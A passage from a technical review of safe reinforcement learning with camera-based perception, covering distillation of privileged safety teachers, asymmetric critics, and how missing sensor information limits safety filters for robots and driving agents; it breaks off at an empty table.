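They tested the method on six tasks with vector input and three with images, using TD3 with a multiplier as the underlying algorithm for both. On images, the best results came from their method and from one that trains the latent state to predict the sum of future costs. A method that learns only by matching altered copies of the same image did badly with the car in Goal, where its reward and cost were both close to zero. Another, which predicts later latent states but not costs, exceeded the cost limit in the other two tasks. These results agree with Safe SLAC's choice to include the cost in training, since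 compressing the image well was not enough.

The vector tests show that some problems arise even without a camera. On the harder Goal task, with a cost limit of 10, removing the feasibility score reduced the reward from 12.7 to 7.1 and left the cost at about 10. Extracting safety information was evidently difficult even from exact distances. In these tests the policy normally received the raw vector alongside the latent state. When Cen and colleagues removed the raw vector, the reward fell to 5.9, again at a cost of about 10, because the compression had discarded information that the robot needed to reach its goals. In their image tests the policy had only the latent state, so it may have lost reward in the same way, in addition to any loss from what the camera failed to show.

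### Lower cost from doing less

Some of the low costs above came from agents that achieved very little. Safe SLAC in Push and the image-matching method in Goal both stayed under their limits but earned little reward. Huang and colleagues point out that the robot starts each episode of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks in a safe place, so it could have zero cost by standing still. It would not need to recognise any hazards in its images.

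Two papers on a single method, published three months apart, show how this can distort a safety result. In June, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, proposed using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, to warn a driving agent of collisions. The policy itself works from a vector, and the images matter only during training. CLIP compares each image with descriptions of good driving and with descriptions of danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The good-driving score adds a bonus to the reward. The average danger score enters the update of the Lagrange multiplier, which depends on

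(average cost − 25) + 0.01 × (average danger score − 0.5)

Tetteh and Fleming argued that the danger score rises several steps before a collision, so the multiplier could grow before costs accumulated. They credited this anticipation with reducing the catastrophe rate, their term for the share of episodes with a cost above 100, from 41% to 26% in the Medium setting of MetaDrive, a driving simulator.

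Tetteh and Fleming (2026) withdrew the explanation in their September paper, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. The danger score lies between 0 and 1, so the second term in the update can never exceed 0.005 in size, while the average cost was typically about 15 away from the limit. When they replayed the training records of 189 runs with the danger score removed, the multiplier changed by at most 0.00036. Even a perfect warning would not have helped, because averaging the scores over many episodes erases the order in which danger and collision occurred.

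In FormulaOne, CLIP's scores were also poor warnings of a collision. They tended to be lower, not higher, in the 1 to 40 steps before one than at other times. On a measure where 1 is a perfect warning and 0.5 a useless one, all 96 values were below 0.5. This check was not run in MetaDrive, where the reward bonus could in principle still have carried some warning.

The improvement in MetaDrive also moved to a different setting:

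| MetaDrive setting | June, without CLIP | June, with CLIP | September, without CLIP | September, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 35% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% | 26% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% | 31% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

For the September figures, they tested each policy on 50 episodes instead of 20 and kept the traffic fixed, because the simulator could otherwise change it at every reset. They also doubled the training runs in the Hard setting to ten per method. The gain in Medium disappeared, performance in Easy became clearly worse with CLIP, and a new gain appeared in Hard.

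Inactivity may explain part of that gain. With CLIP, 28.6% of the Hard episodes had no cost and a return below 20, which suggests that the car hardly moved, compared with 5.2% without CLIP. Most of these episodes came from two of the ten training runs, so inactivity can't explain the whole gain. The catastrophe rate is still lower with CLIP, at about 21% compared with 28%, after leaving out the two runs per method that contribute most to the difference. However, chance differences between training runs could produce a gap of that size. When Tetteh and Fleming trained five more policies with the same CLIP settings, the catastrophe rate was 27.6%, not far below the 31.6% without CLIP.

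The FormulaOne results were much weaker evidence of safety. In June, the version with CLIP appeared to be the only one that earned a substantial reward, about 32, while keeping most of its training runs within the cost limit. Nearly all of that reward was the bonus for images that matched descriptions of good driving. In September, Tetteh and Fleming measured a return of 0.06 without the bonus. They also found that no car completed even the first of the route's seven stages in 1,000 episodes from 20 runs on Level 2.

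Across six training methods, average cost and distance travelled had a correlation of 0.978. Much of this correlation comes from two methods whose cars drove much further than the rest. The other four covered similar distances, but their costs still differed by a factor of 2.5, so distance doesn't fully explain cost. None of the six policies could drive the route, so a low cost is little evidence of how safely a policy would drive it.

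Huang and colleagues' agent did much better on Level 1 of the same racing task, where it earned a reward of 25.3 from camera images with almost no cost. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests on that level, plain PPO earned an average of 1.6 from vector input, with a cost of 217. This suggests that Huang and colleagues' agent did not keep its cost low by standing still. The two set-ups differ in more than their inputs, however, so the comparison does not show that images are better than vectors.

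## Distilling a privileged safety rule into a camera-based student

A designer who already has a safe lidar policy, or a safety filter that works on exact distances, does not have to start again from random exploration on images. Distillation trains a camera-based student to copy the actions of that policy or filter, its teacher. Over all the recorded pairs of image and action, training reduces the average of

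‖student's action from the image − teacher's action from the exact state‖²

Once the student's actions are close enough to the teacher's, the designer removes the teacher and lets the student drive.

### Why the student has to practise driving

Training the student only on images from the teacher's own drives is called behaviour cloning. A careful teacher stays well clear of hazards, so almost none of these images are taken ten centimetres from one. The student copies the teacher imperfectly and drifts closer to hazards than the teacher would. It then sees images unlike those in its training data, makes larger errors and drifts closer still.

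Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, quote a bound on the damage. If ε is the average mismatch between the two policies' action probabilities and R is the largest reward or penalty in a single step, the student loses at most

2√2 · R · √ε / (1−γ)²

compared with the teacher. The same formula limits the extra cost if R stands for the largest cost of a step. The squared term is there because one wrong action can affect every step after it.

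The usual remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The student controls the robot, and at each state it reaches, the teacher computes the action it would have taken. The robot doesn't carry out the teacher's action. The designer adds it to the data with the camera image, retrains the student on everything collected so far, and repeats. This is easy in a simulator, because the teacher is a program that can label any state. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) compared DAgger with behaviour cloning on simulated bodies controlled from images. Behaviour cloning did well with a simple walker but fell short with a humanoid and a dog, while DAgger gave the best results on all three.

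### The information gap

DAgger does not help when the teacher's action depends on something the image doesn't show. Suppose a teacher approaches a blind corner at 3 m/s when a pedestrian is standing behind it and at 10 m/s otherwise. The images are identical in the two cases, and a pedestrian is there one time in ten. If the student answers this image with speed v, its expected squared error is

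0.1 × (v − 3)² + 0.9 × (v − 10)²

which is smallest at v = 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.3. The error at that speed is 4.41, and no amount of further training can reduce it.

So the student drives at 9.3 m/s whether or not anyone is there. With brakes that slow it by 6 m/s each second, it needs about 7.2 metres to stop, while the teacher needs 0.75 metres. Each of the teacher's speeds was safe when it used them, but their average is unsafe when there is a pedestrian. The student's speed also depends on how common pedestrians are in the training data, not on how bad it would be to hit one. If pedestrians were there half the time, it would drive at 6.5 m/s.

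In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap. They prove that a perfectly trained student's action probabilities for each observation are the average of the teacher's over all the states that produce that observation. Their result applies to a training loss that compares probabilities instead of speeds. At the corner, such a student would randomly choose 10 m/s nine times in ten and 3 m/s otherwise, so it would pass 90% of the pedestrians at full speed.

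A sensible driver who can't see round the corner would slow down every time, or swing wide to get a better view. The teacher never demonstrates either, because its input always includes what is there. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this problem with four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 and opens with a code that an agent can learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and the good one changes every episode. The teacher's input includes which door is good, so it opens that one. A student that copies the teacher isn't given this information, so it picks one of the three at random and averages −0.67, when it could have earned 1 by learning the code.

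According to Mammadov and colleagues, a student can match its teacher exactly if the teacher's action depends only on what the student's observation determines. They tested what happens otherwise in a small grid world with obstacles, where the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells and the student sees only the three in front of it. The teacher reached the goal in every episode. It could slip sideways without turning, so it never showed the student how to turn and look. Behaviour cloning reached the goal in 12% of episodes and DAgger in 15%. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on the student's observations succeeded every time, so the observations were good enough for an agent that had learned to look around. (The failures include running out of time as well as collisions, so 85% is not a collision rate.)

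In another of their tasks, DAgger raised success from 28% to 84%, so most of behaviour cloning's shortfall on that task came from unfamiliar states rather than missing information. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the same information as the teacher, all the imitation methods matched or approached the teacher's performance.

A driving study gives a second check on how much distillation loses when it hides nothing. Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, trained two driving policies on lists of nearby vehicles, lanes and road edges, then used DAgger to distil each into students that received the same lists. The students also inherited most of the teacher's network, which made their job easier. For the larger teacher, the combined rate of collisions and leaving the road went from 0.052 to 0.050 on one set of maps and from 0.039 to 0.040 on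 another. The smaller teacher's rate fell from 0.245 to 0.226 on the first set but rose from 0.181 to 0.205 on the second. The distillation used only the first set, whereas the teachers had trained on both, which may explain the rise. (These are the students with an ordinary output layer. Hartmann and Naghizadeh's main method adds a layer that enforces road boundaries from exact map data, so it tests more than distillation.)

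### Restricting what the teacher may use

Designers often try to repair the student with further reinforcement learning, as *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) describes. This can be slow. In the door example, the student would first have to unlearn its habit of opening the other three doors and then find the code by chance.

The alternative is to change the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a penalty from the teacher's reward when the teacher takes actions that the student can't match. Its motivating example is a teacher that receives the distances to obstacles and a student that receives only images. In Mammadov and colleagues' grid world, this method raised the student's success rate to 74% but lowered the teacher's to 95%.

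Mammadov and colleagues' method restricts the teacher's input. Two encoders, one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's, learn to produce the same short code for the same moment and different codes for different moments. Information that only the teacher has can't help the codes match, so the encoders tend to drop it. The teacher then learns its task from the code alone, and the student runs the same policy on its own code. In the grid world, teacher and student both reached the goal every time. But when the experimenters also let the teacher's reward influence the encoders, the code included private information again, and the student's success rate fell to 18% while the teacher's stayed at 99%.

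### Distillation or direct training on images

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses when distillation is enough. According to Song and colleagues' summary of the positive result, an algorithm with privileged information can learn a near-optimal policy in a manageable number of steps if the last few observations and actions always reveal the true state. Without privileged information, the number of steps can grow exponentially with how many observations the agent needs to remember.

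Cameras rarely meet that condition exactly, so Song and colleagues study a model in which each observation identifies the state, except that with a small probability δ it may be misleading. If the state changes predictably, earlier images help correct a misleading one, and the student's loss is roughly proportional to δ, plus a term that shrinks as the student receives more images. If the state changes randomly, earlier images reveal little about the present. In the worst case, the student's behaviour then departs from the teacher's by an amount that grows with δ times the length of the episode, however many images the student receives. Reinforcement learning on images does not have this limit, because it searches for the best policy given the images instead of copying a teacher that doesn't need them.

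Their experiments agree with the theory. Without motor noise, DAgger beat reinforcement learning on images and took less time. As noise increased, reinforcement learning caught up and then overtook it. The best teacher for an agent with noisy motors was one trained with even more noise. Such a teacher acts more similarly in similar states, so it does less harm when the student confuses those states. None of these tasks had a safety constraint. A pedestrian who may stop or turn at any moment is presumably closer to the noisy case, which is a reason to doubt that distillation alone will be enough around people.

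### A safety filter that needs only a camera

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether an explicit safety rule survives the move to a camera. The teacher is a filter based on a control barrier function, which limits how fast a robot may approach danger. The student is a network that receives three recent colour images, the robot's speed and the action a navigation policy proposes, and outputs a corrected action. The student does not build a map, measure depth or locate the robot.

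A wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting fixed obstacles or a walking person. Yoo and colleagues built photorealistic simulations of a real outdoor area, lobby and library. In each, they tested three image-based navigation policies: one trained by imitating a planner, one trained by reinforcement learning, and ViNT, a general navigation model they used without further training. They ran 100 trials for each policy in each place, with the same starting points, goals and walking paths for every filter. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of policy and place.

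| Filter | Reached goal | No collision | Hit fixed obstacle | Hit person | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 53.0% | 25.4% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| Teacher | 76.8% | 91.5% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 14.7% |
| Student | 74.0% | 86.1% | 3.1% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Teacher without velocity margin | 74.6% | 87.4% | 0.6% | 12.1% | 12.8% |
| Student without velocity margin | 73.6% | 82.8% | 1.9% | 15.3% | 9.2% |

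The teacher raised the collision-free rate by 38.5 percentage points and the student by 33.1, so the student kept about 86% of the teacher's gain. But the student still collided about 1.6 times as often as the teacher (13.9% of trials versus 8.5%). The 86% figure is more useful for deciding whether to add the student filter where there is none, and the collision ratio for deciding whether a camera could replace exact tracking of people and obstacles. The student did worse than the teacher and better than no filter in all nine combinations, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either difference.

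The student collided 5.4 percentage points more often than the teacher, but its success rate was only 2.8 points lower because it also ran out of time less often. Comparing only success rates would have missed about half of the safety loss. The student was much better at avoiding fixed obstacles than at avoiding people. It cut collisions with obstacles by almost 90% but collisions with people by only half.

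The reinforcement learning policy allows a rough comparison between distillation and direct training on images. Its reward included a penalty for collisions, and it trained separately in each place, yet it collided in about half of its trials without a filter and in about 15% with the student filter. A better algorithm might have learned more from the same images, but here the robot clearly gained something from distillation that it had not learned from the penalty.

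The student also did better than two earlier filters, SAFER-Splat and NeRF-CBF, which use a 3D model of the scene. Yoo and colleagues gave both filters the person's exact position during the tests, but their collision-free rates still averaged only about 73% and 66%. Neither filter uses the person's speed. This suggests that a camera-based filter can be safer than one with better information if it has a better rule.

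### What made the student work

Yoo and colleagues excluded from the teacher's input anything the student could not have seen. The teacher receives distances to fixed obstacles only within the camera's field of view, and it accounts for the person only if they appear in at least one of the student's three images. It estimates the person's velocity from where they were when last in view, then projects their position forward to the present.

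At the blind corner, a teacher under this rule would act the same way whether or not the pedestrian was there, so its labels would no longer contradict each other, but it would probably go round the corner at full speed both times. Mammadov and colleagues' teacher learns its task under the restriction and can learn to look first, whereas Yoo and colleagues' teacher applies a fixed formula that includes no caution about people it has never seen. The restriction makes the teacher easier to copy but less safe, which may explain some of its 8.5% collision rate. Yoo and colleagues did not test a teacher with full access to the simulator, so the 86% does not measure the whole loss from replacing exact states with a camera.

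An estimate of someone's velocity goes out of date as soon as they change pace, so the teacher allows for error. Its basic rule is

closing speed ≤ μ + λ × (sideways speed)²

where μ and λ are positive and depend on the distance to the obstacle. Someone crossing the robot's path has a higher sideways speed than someone walking straight towards it, so the rule lets the robot close in faster. The barrier function h is the right-hand side minus the left. The teacher replaces h with h − βσ, where σ estimates how far errors in the person's velocity could change h, and β sets how cautious to be. Yoo and colleagues assume that pedestrians change speed more often than direction, so the margin is larger when an error along the person's path would matter most.

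Removing the margin raised the teacher's collisions with people from 7.3% to 12.1% and the student's from 10.8% to 15.3%. Without the margin, both filters timed out slightly less often and hit slightly fewer fixed obstacles. The student had evidently copied the extra caution even though it never received velocity as an input. Yoo and colleagues describe the margin as a way to be more careful, not as a probabilistic guarantee.

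They also labelled many actions for each image. A recorded drive contains only one proposed action at each moment, so a student can't learn from it where the line between safe and unsafe actions lies. For each recorded image and speed, they sampled other actions, with extra samples near that line, and used the teacher to correct each one. This turned about 1.5 million examples per place into 12 million without more driving. The extra labels lowered the collision-free rate from 83.6% to 81.6% for students trained on drives by a single navigation policy, but raised it from 83.9% to 86.1% for students trained on drives by all three.

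The last addition is meant to discourage the student from ignoring the images. Most proposed actions are already safe, so the teacher leaves them unchanged, and a student can get a low average error by copying the proposed action without using the image. Yoo and colleagues therefore trained the image-processing part of the network to predict whether a person is in view. The predictor does not receive the proposed action, so it has to rely on the images. They removed the predictor after training and did not report results for a student trained without it, so its contribution is unknown.

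Half of the training drives had no filter and half had the teacher's filter, so the student saw both dangerous situations and the ones that a good filter produces. The training did not use DAgger, which would have added the student's own drives. Those drives probably fall somewhere between the two kinds, and training on them as well might have closed some of the gap.

### Real robots

Yoo and colleagues then ran 180 episodes in the three real places, half with the filter and half without. Five people who did not appear in the training data walked around as moving obstacles. With the filter, 71 of 90 episodes were free of collisions, compared with 39 of 90 without it. Collisions with people fell from 29 to 10 and with fixed obstacles from 22 to 9, while timeouts rose from 2 to 9.

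The filtered robot collided in 21% of the real episodes, compared with 13.9% of the simulated trials. The unfiltered policies also collided more often in reality, so the real episodes may have been harder. The teacher could not be tested in reality for comparison, since nobody could supply it with exact positions. Each student encountered new people in the real tests but had trained on a simulation of the same place. Yoo and colleagues leave unfamiliar places to future work.

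A second example uses a robot dog with a depth camera instead of a colour one. Depth images already contain distances, so the student has less to infer. In *E2DRL*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to walk round wide obstacles and crouch under low ones, giving it the exact position and size of each obstacle. They used DAgger to distil the teacher into a student with a memory of earlier images. The teacher controlled the robot at first, and the student gradually took over.

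The student matched the teacher at walking round obstacles up to 0.9 metres wide. Both reliably passed under obstacles 0.28 metres or more above the ground. Below that the student began to fail, while the teacher still succeeded down to 0.24 metres, close to the robot's minimum height. The student was therefore less safe than the teacher where a centimetre or two of clearance mattered, and a test with roomier obstacles would not have shown this difference. The student could handle harder obstacles than a policy trained directly on images could. On the real robot, it succeeded in all five trials with obstacles on the ground and four of five with overhanging ones. In the failed trial, it hit the lower of two obstacles, at 0.27 metres.

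*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distils a teacher that helps a robot arm avoid obstacles into a student that loses only information about the task, such as the position of the target object. The student still receives the position and size of each nearby obstacle, so this distillation does not test whether obstacle avoidance survives a change in perception.

### Giving the privileged information to the critic

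A designer can also use exact states without training a student to imitate a teacher. In asymmetric actor-critic training, the policy works from images throughout, and only the critic, which predicts future reward or cost, receives the exact state. The designer discards the critic after training.

This avoids the averaging problem at the blind corner. Whenever the policy drives at 10 m/s towards a hidden pedestrian, the critic predicts a high cost. The policy gets the same camera input when no pedestrian is there, so training pushes it to slow down on every approach once the expected cost outweighs the time saved. It could also learn to swing wide to see around the corner. But the policy has to discover these actions by trial and error.

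The critic needs to know what the policy has observed as well as the exact state. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows that a critic that sees only the state, which is a common design, can mislead the policy. Suppose a pedestrian has just stepped behind a van. A robot that saw this may slow down, and one that was facing the other way may not. The state is the same in both cases but the expected cost is different, and a critic that sees only the state cannot account for the difference. Giving the critic the policy's observations as well makes the training signal right on average. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that the signal stays right on average if the critic receives any signal that depends on the state, and finds that a well-chosen part of the state can work as well as all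 of it. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) analyses how such training converges with simple linear critics to explain why the extra information helps.

In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to safe reinforcement learning, with privileged critics for both reward and cost. They report better safety and higher reward than earlier methods on Safety-Gymnasium and another benchmark. They also use exact states to train the agent's world model and cost predictor, so the gains can't be attributed to the critics alone.

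Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They claim that a critic without privileged information underestimates future risk, because the best achievable value is at least as high for an agent that knows the state. This is true of reward, which the agent tries to maximise, but they apply the same formula to cost, which it tries to minimise. Better information would help the agent incur less cost, so the inequality should point the other way. A critic that works from images may still underestimate risk in practice, but this proof doesn't show it.

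Mu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?*, compared distillation against training with a privileged critic on 16 simulated tasks, mostly handling objects with robot arms and hands. Distillation did much better on hard tasks, defined as those where even a policy with exact states needs more than 4 million steps to learn, and about as well or slightly worse on easy ones. Its results also varied less between training runs. They measured only task performance, in tasks where the camera shows most of what matters. A privileged critic should have its greatest advantage when something is out of the camera's view and the safe response is to slow down or look, which these tasks hardly test.

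## When the new sensor cannot show what the constraint depends on

A privileged critic can train a policy to slow down wherever something might be hidden, but the deployed policy cannot learn from the critic whether something is hidden this time. The policy's weights stay fixed after training. They can store facts that hold in every episode, such as how fast a pan heats up on a hot plate. A particular pan's temperature varies between episodes, so the robot has to get it from its sensors.

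Mootz, Amani and Akhavian state this as a short proposition in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026). Let g(x) be the observation that a state x produces, and let E be the encoder that turns an observation into a latent state. If g(x) = g(x′), then E(g(x)) = E(g(x′)), and any filter that works on the latent state makes the same decision about an action in both states. If the action is safe in x and unsafe in x′, that decision is wrong in one of them. The observation can include earlier images, so memory helps only if those images differ between the two cases. A better encoder can keep information that the first one discarded, but it can't recover information missing from the observation.

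How much this costs depends on the task. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) proved a cap on the expected reward of any policy that uses a given sensor, however the designer trains it and however much it remembers. For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, the cap is

best reward ≤ D⁻¹(R⊥ | I(o; s))

R⊥ is the best reward available without using the sensor, and I(o; s) is the information the observation o carries about the state s. D⁻¹(q | c) is the largest p for which a coin that lands heads with probability p differs by at most c, on a standard measure of difference, from a coin that lands heads with probability q. If R⊥ is 0.5 and I(o; s) is 0.14 bits, no policy can earn more than about 0.72.

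In one of their examples, a robot is in a row of cells, with a goal in one cell and lava in another. Moving left, right, right reaches the goal from every starting cell, so a robot with a useless sensor can earn 3.425, close to the cap of 3.5 for that sensor. A missing fact does little harm if the same action is right whatever the fact is.

### A pan of wax on a hot plate

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, tested safety filters on a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hot plate, under the constraint that the wax must not overheat. A colour camera can show that the wax has melted, but not how hot it is, which requires an infrared camera. They call this an estimation gap, meaning that the current observation does not reveal whether the agent is violating the constraint.

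They trained world models on 180 recordings of a person raising and lowering the arm. A classifier ℓ(z) learned to score each latent state z as positive if the wax was safe and negative if it was too hot, with labels computed from the infrared images. The filter then learned a value V for each latent state. Leaving out a discount factor, V satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z)}

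V is the lowest safety score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as it can from now on. When a proposed action would lower V to a small margin above zero, the filter replaces that action with the one it rates safest. The filter derives both the warning and the replacement from the same latent state, so either can be wrong if temperature is missing.

In the tests, the task policy held the pan in place, and only the filter could lift it. Kim and colleagues ran 20 trials with each filter. They measured temperature by the brightness of the wax in the infrared image and counted anything above 0.75 as overheating.

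| Model's input | What the model learned to reconstruct | Lifted the pan | Brightness when the filter stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour | Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The agent lifted the pan in 15% of trials when the filter used only colour images, and in every trial when the filter had an infrared camera. The margin of error is wide with twenty trials, but not wide enough to explain this difference. The 95% intervals for the success rate are 4% to 39% with only colour images and 80% to 100% with the infrared camera.

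On average, the colour-only filter stepped in well below the limit, so late warnings don't explain most of the failures. Its replacement action usually left the pan where it was.

A simulation by the same team shows how training can produce such a filter. A vehicle heats up while it sits on a hot plate, and the colour camera shows burn marks only after it drives off. The filter trained on colour images made the vehicle stay on the plate, because in its world model failure appeared only when a vehicle left. A filter also trained on infrared images made the vehicle drive off before it overheated. Kim and colleagues designed the simulation to hide the heat from the colour camera, so it illustrates a mechanism but does not measure how common the problem is.

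### How 87% accuracy hid the problem

To find such gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the image X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the safety label before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference, I(Y; X), divided by H(Y) is 0 if the image carries no information about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label. This ratio was 0.221 for colour images, 0.801 for infrared images and 0.853 for both together.

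A classifier that used only colour images was right 87.0% of the time, against 97.9% with both cameras. This gap makes the problem look much smaller than it is, because most of the images were safe. In a made-up example with 85 safe images and 15 unsafe ones, a classifier that recognises 83 of the safe images but only 4 of the unsafe ones is 87% accurate, while one that always answers "safe" is 85% accurate. The first classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe images, is 62%, and guessing gives 50%. The real colour classifier had a balanced accuracy of 62.6%.

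The mutual-information figures are lower-bound estimates. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output and measured how much its predictions reduced uncertainty, so a better classifier might have found more information in the same images. Their final evaluation on the real robot also used only four recordings. A low estimate is a good reason to look for another sensor, but it doesn't prove that the images lack the information.

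### Training with a sensor that is absent at deployment

The third filter in the table needed an infrared camera only during training. Its world model received only colour images, but during training it had to reconstruct the infrared images too. Kim and colleagues then removed the infrared camera, and the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. However, it intervened earlier than the filter with infrared input, and at much more variable temperatures.

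The mutual-information score of its encoder was only 0.15, so the infrared training had not made the current temperature easier to read from a colour image. The training probably taught the model the effect of each action: wax on the plate gets hotter, and lifting the pan reduces the risk. These effects are the same in every episode, so the weights can store them. The diagnostic couldn't have predicted which of the two colour-input filters would work, since both had low scores.

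This was an easy case for the remedy because lifting the pan prevents overheating at any temperature, much as the moves left, right, right work from any cell. If the wax also had to stay above a minimum temperature, a robot that didn't know the temperature could not safely choose between lifting and waiting.

In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar remedy on a wider range of tasks. Their teacher had cameras and touch sensors. The student had only cameras and learned to match the teacher's actions and some of its internal activations. Their results are success rates, which measure how well useful behaviour survives the loss of a sensor, not how safe that behaviour is.

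| Tasks | Cameras only | Cameras and touch | Trained with touch, deployed without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simulated tasks, average | 61.5% | 79.5% | 77.5% |
| Four real tasks, average | 50.0% | 76.3% | 72.5% |
| Pull out a key (simulated) | 36% | 62% | 42% |
| Insert into a hole (simulated) | 25% | 85% | 25% |
| Grasp and classify (simulated) | 48% | 99% | 51% |

The student came close to the teacher on both averages but gained little or nothing on the last three tasks. Some of the improvement came from distillation itself, because copying a teacher without touch sensors raised the first average to 66.0%.

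Yang and colleagues point out that the three failures could have happened either because the images lacked the information or because training failed to extract it. *PredTac* (2026) gives a reason to suspect missing information in some insertion tasks, since a robot's wrist camera can show the same view whether a USB plug is touching nothing, touching the edge, or partly in. But the student nearly matched its teacher at inserting a tube, so a designer can't tell from the type of task alone whether the remedy will work.

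Switching off a sensor that a policy has learned to use can leave it worse off than if it had never had the sensor. In *FELT* (2026), a policy trained with touch received zeros in place of its touch readings. On three of four tasks, it succeeded less often than a camera-only policy. It wiped a board successfully in 50% of trials, compared with 65% for the camera-only policy and 90% with real touch readings. Each figure comes from only 20 trials.

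### A bottle that may contain rice

In Kim and colleagues' second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle, and the constraint was not to spill rice. The colour camera shows rice on the table, but not whether there is any in the bottle. This is a prediction gap, meaning that the observations show a violation only after it has happened. A second model also received readings from a touch sensor, which give some indication of whether the bottle is full.

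On recorded data, the colour-only model predicted safe outcomes almost as well as the model with touch, scoring 0.988 against 0.991 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when the two disagreed, the colour-only model was wrong about three times out of four. Kim and colleagues then ran 50 tilts that caused spills. For many of them, the colour-only model predicted a lower chance of spilling than the model with touch did.

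The filter used the model to predict the result of each proposed sequence. It allowed the sequence only if the predicted chance of a spill stayed below a threshold, and otherwise held the arm still. Kim and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses known spills to limit the share of new spills the filter should let through, here to about 12%. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch but 0.02 for the colour-only model, because the colour-only model had predicted almost no chance of a spill in a few cases where one occurred.

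| Model | Poured from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials. Both filters kept spills close to the target, but the colour-only filter also blocked most of the harmless movements. Its two rates, 7 and 9 trials out of 50, are so close that its decisions may not have depended on what was in the bottle. A controller that ignored the camera and poured at random one time in six would have done about as well. When the model is useless, calibration still limits spills, but only by blocking nearly all useful actions.

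### When time reveals the missing fact

A single image may lack a fact that a sequence of images reveals. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, work out when this helps, using a system with an observed quantity x₁ and a hidden one x₂:

ẋ₁ = u + c·x₂ and ẋ₂ = b·x₁ − a·x₂

Here u is the robot's action, and the dots mark rates of change. If c is not zero, the hidden quantity x₂ affects how the observed quantity x₁ changes, so the robot can calculate x₂ = (ẋ₁ − u)/c. If c is small, this estimate is very sensitive to noise.

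If c is zero, x₂ does not affect the observations. When a is positive, x₂ settles by itself and stays bounded as long as x₁ does, so the designer can allow for its worst value with a finite, though possibly large, margin. When a is negative, small initial differences in x₂ grow without limit. Two runs can then produce identical observations while one stays safe and the other becomes increasingly dangerous, so no monitor that relies on those observations can tell them apart.

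In that last case the model's prediction error is zero, because it predicts everything it observes. An engineer who checked only how well a world model predicts its own latent states would find nothing wrong. A margin can still work if the harm stays below some fixed limit however large x₂ becomes.

### Facts that the camera shows and the encoder discards

A filter can also miss a hazard that is clearly visible in the image. In their November paper, Mootz and colleagues steered a ball through a maze with a block in it. The camera showed the block, but the readings of the ball's position and speed did not. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other.

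A filter that used the latent state of an ordinary world model did not tell the two scenes apart in any of the pairs. A separate encoder, trained only to predict safety from the same inputs, led to the right decision in both scenes for 86% of the pairs. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training led to the right decisions for only 10%, perhaps because the encoder still had to serve its original purpose.

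Mootz and colleagues calibrated all the filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The filter on the ordinary world model met that target overall, but it accepted 15.3% of the unsafe actions that involved the block, compared with 2.9% for the filter on the separate encoder. It also refused 30% of safe actions, compared with 16%. When the filters supervised a planner, the ball reached 39% of reachable goals with the ordinary model's filter and 72% with either the separate encoder's filter or no filter.

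When a camera-based filter fails, an engineer can therefore train a new encoder to predict only the safety label, to check whether the images contain the information the label depends on. If the encoder succeeds, they do, but if it fails, they may still contain it. When images do show the hazard, a filter can work from them. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built one that predicts and mitigates failures that a camera can see, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

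### Hidden people, unseen forces and glass

Kim and colleagues chose two tasks in which they could control exactly what each sensor revealed. Measurements from other settings suggest that the problem also occurs outside such tasks.

In *CarlaNCAP*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) simulated emergency-braking tests in which a car meets a pedestrian or a cyclist. Every test used the same kind of detector and the same braking strength.

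| Test | Frames in which the car's camera detected the person | Collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|
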